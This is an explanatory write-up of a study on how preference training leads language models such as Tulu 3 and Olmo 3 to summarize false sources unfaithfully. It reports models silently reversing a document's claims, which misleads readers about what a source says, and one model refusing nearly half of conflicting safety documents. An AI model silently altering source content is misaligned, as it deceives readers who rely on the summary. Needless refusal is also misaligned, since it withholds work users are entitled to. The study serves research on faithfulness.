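| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO roughly doubled the gap in the Olmo models and increased it fourfold in one Tulu model and sevenfold in the other. Nearly all of the change came from the conflicting sources. On contested questions, the gap stayed within about 3 points of zero, so the models seem to override a source only when they hold a firm belief about its claim.

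The last stage of training narrowed the gap in two models and left it almost unchanged in the other two. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on those models, this stage rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. It does not directly reward faithful summaries. Tulu 3 8B also recovered less than the 2.9-point drop in its gap suggests, because the share of conflicting sources that it silently reversed rose from 18.5 to 20.0 percent.

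### Silent reversals and open corrections

Tulu 3 70B changed most on safety topics. After DPO, the share of conflicting safety documents it summarized faithfully fell from 90.9 to 36.3 percent, and the share it silently reversed rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. Hedged summaries, which might weaken "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent, so a reader could not detect most of the new errors from the summary.

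Two examples from the study show the difference between a silent reversal and an open correction:

| | Claim in the source | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reversal | People with mental illness are inherently dangerous to others. | A major international collaboration found "no empirical evidence" for this claim. |
| Open correction | The MMR vaccine has been conclusively proven to cause autism. | The document claims that a major study proved this. A note in brackets adds that "this contradicts established scientific evidence". |

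Although GPT-4o was instructed to report only what the document stated, its summary reversed the study's conclusion. The summary's claim about mental illness is correct, but it misrepresents the study.

The gap alone does not measure how often readers are misled in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 models and training stages tested, at 32.3 points. But it refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the conflicting safety documents, which is unhelpful but visible to the reader, and silently reversed only 1.3 percent.

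### Who chose the preference pairs?

GPT-4o was the labeler for Tulu 3. The developers collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. This method produced all 334,302 pairs for the 70B model and about 93 percent of the 271,409 pairs for the 8B model.

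The remaining 19,890 pairs for the 8B model needed no judge. GPT-4o removed one requirement from a prompt, and the answer to the altered prompt served as the rejected response to the original prompt.

Olmo 3's data relies less on judgment. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs in which the chosen answer always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, with no labeler comparing the two. The Olmo models that Zahraei and colleagues tested trained on a mixture of these pairs, pairs judged by a GPT model, and pairs from longer conversations. The Olmo results therefore concern preference training in general, while the Tulu results concern training on AI labels.

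The rule of always choosing Qwen3 32B's answers could widen the gap even without a labeler. Larger models override sources more often. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. If Qwen3 32B also overrides sources more often than Qwen3 0.6B does, the rule would teach the policy to do the same. Zahraei and colleagues did not test this.

An existing experiment offers a way to separate the two causes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) started from the same supervised version of Tulu 3 8B and ran DPO on simple preference pairs from weak models. The resulting model matched the official DPO model's average score on general tests. If it also has a wide gap on conflicting sources, GPT-4o's ratings were not necessary to produce one.

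### Did the labels penalize faithful summaries?

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of objectionable sources were marked as rejected in the preference pairs because responses were supposed to be "harmless and helpful". They give no count of such pairs, and harmlessness is not among the four criteria in GPT-4o's instructions for Tulu 3.

The instructions could still penalize a faithful summary for a different reason. The truthfulness prompt tells GPT-4o to lower the rating of a response that contradicts established knowledge, and also of one that contradicts its input. A faithful summary of a false document can seem to do the first, and a silent reversal does the second. The honesty and helpfulness prompts also ask whether a response is correct. Here are invented ratings for two summaries of the document about mental illness:

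| Summary | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Silently reversed | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |

With these ratings, the reversed summary wins even though GPT-4o flagged that it disobeyed the instruction. A labeler that judged correctness only by agreement with the source would choose the faithful summary.

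To measure what a model learns from the labels, the researchers used Tulu 3's reward model, which was trained on the 8B model's preference pairs. They wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document from fixed templates, in two formats, and scored both with the reward model. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4 percent of pairs on contested questions, 78.6 percent on safety topics, and 50.0 percent, or chance, on health misinformation. On plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth, it scored higher in only 23.1 percent.

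These results are more consistent with a penalty for repeating false factual claims than with one for repeating offensive claims. For statements directed at social groups, the reward model preferred the faithful response in 93.9 percent of pairs in one category and 71.6 percent in the other.

When models wrote the responses, the reward model scored the unfaithful ones on safety topics slightly higher on average, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers scored responses from successive steps of DPO training, the unfaithful ones averaged higher at every step for both Tulu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B. The differences were statistically significant at all eight steps for Olmo but only four of ten for Tulu. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to writing quality, because the models' corrections were fluent and well organized while the template versions were crude. If they are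 right, writing quality affected these scores more than faithfulness to the source did.

The team also repeated the DPO stage for Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 new pairs in which the chosen summary of a conflicting source was always the faithful one. In a test without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the gap was 10.7 points, about half the original DPO model's 21.6. However, the supervised model from which both versions started had a gap of only 6.3 points in the same test, and it was faithful to slightly more of the conflicting sources (88.4 percent, against 86.7 after the new training). Training on the new pairs therefore widened the gap much less than the original training did, but it did not improve on the starting model. Using far fewer pairs than the original training may also have limited the change.

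### Training without safety data

In a more direct test of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on all of Tulu 3's data and once without the safety-related examples, which a language model had identified. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training equal. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Topics | Supervised, all data | Supervised, no safety data | DPO, all data | DPO, no safety data |
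|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Filtering out the safety data left 93 percent of the overall gap after DPO. On safety topics, the gap fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so 81 percent of it remained. The filter clearly removed a lot of safety training, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but these results suggest that it contributes and that most of the gap on those topics has other causes.

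Labels that reward factual correction could be one of those causes. The filter's instructions were to keep responses that correct facts or disagree without trying to moderate content, so a pair in which the preferred response silently corrected a fact would probably have stayed in the training data.

### The judge and the invented documents

Five people checked the automatic judge on 100 summaries. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on whether the summary was faithful in all 100 cases, and on the exact type of behavior in 99. The agreement is strong, but all the summaries came from one model. Even for that model, the judge could have an error rate of up to about 3 percent, though that could not explain a rise of 20 points.

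The judge's rules on hedging are more debatable. Under these rules, a summary distorts the source if it adds "claims" or "according to the document" to something the source presents as proven. But Ramnath and colleagues treat the opposite change, presenting a speaker's claim as fact, as an error. The open correction about the vaccine also says the document "claims" its conclusion, so a strict reader of the rules could have classed it as hedging.

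This matters for the study's test on real documents, 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, seven models summarized 37 to 46 percent of the posts unfaithfully, most often by hedging. Some of those summaries may have reasonably attributed claims to the person who wrote the post. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. The posts averaged 38 words and made their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did.

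The high reversal rates therefore apply to confident, official-sounding documents with false claims, not to ordinary use. The Reddit test also did not compare models before and after DPO, so it does not show whether preference training changed how they summarize real posts.

### When should a summary correct its source?

A parent who reads a faithful summary of the false study on infant sleep might put a baby to sleep on its stomach. This risk is a good reason for a model to intervene, especially when the reader is likely to act on the summary and unlikely to check it. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do, but they object to changing the content when someone asks what a document says.

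A silent reversal might protect the parent, but it would lead a doctor or fact-checker to think that a dangerous document contains sound advice. The protection also depends on the model being right. If a new study overturns an older belief, a model that still reflects that belief could reverse a true finding, and the reader would have no reason to check the original.

If the model corrects a false claim openly, the parent gets a warning and the fact-checker still learns what the document says. Some readers may remember the claim and ignore the correction, so a developer might prefer that the model refuse to summarize the most harmful material. A refusal at least does not misrepresent the source.

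Telling a model to stick to the source does not reliably make it do so. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document states, without the model's own knowledge, opinion or judgment. GPT-4o's faithfulness to conflicting sources rose from 78.6 to 96.1 percent. Gemma 3 12B had often reported stereotypes with a separate note disputing them, which the instruction ruled out. Its faithfulness on those topics fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent. A labeling prompt could avoid the same problem by including separate questions about whether the summary matches the source and whether any added correction is clearly marked.
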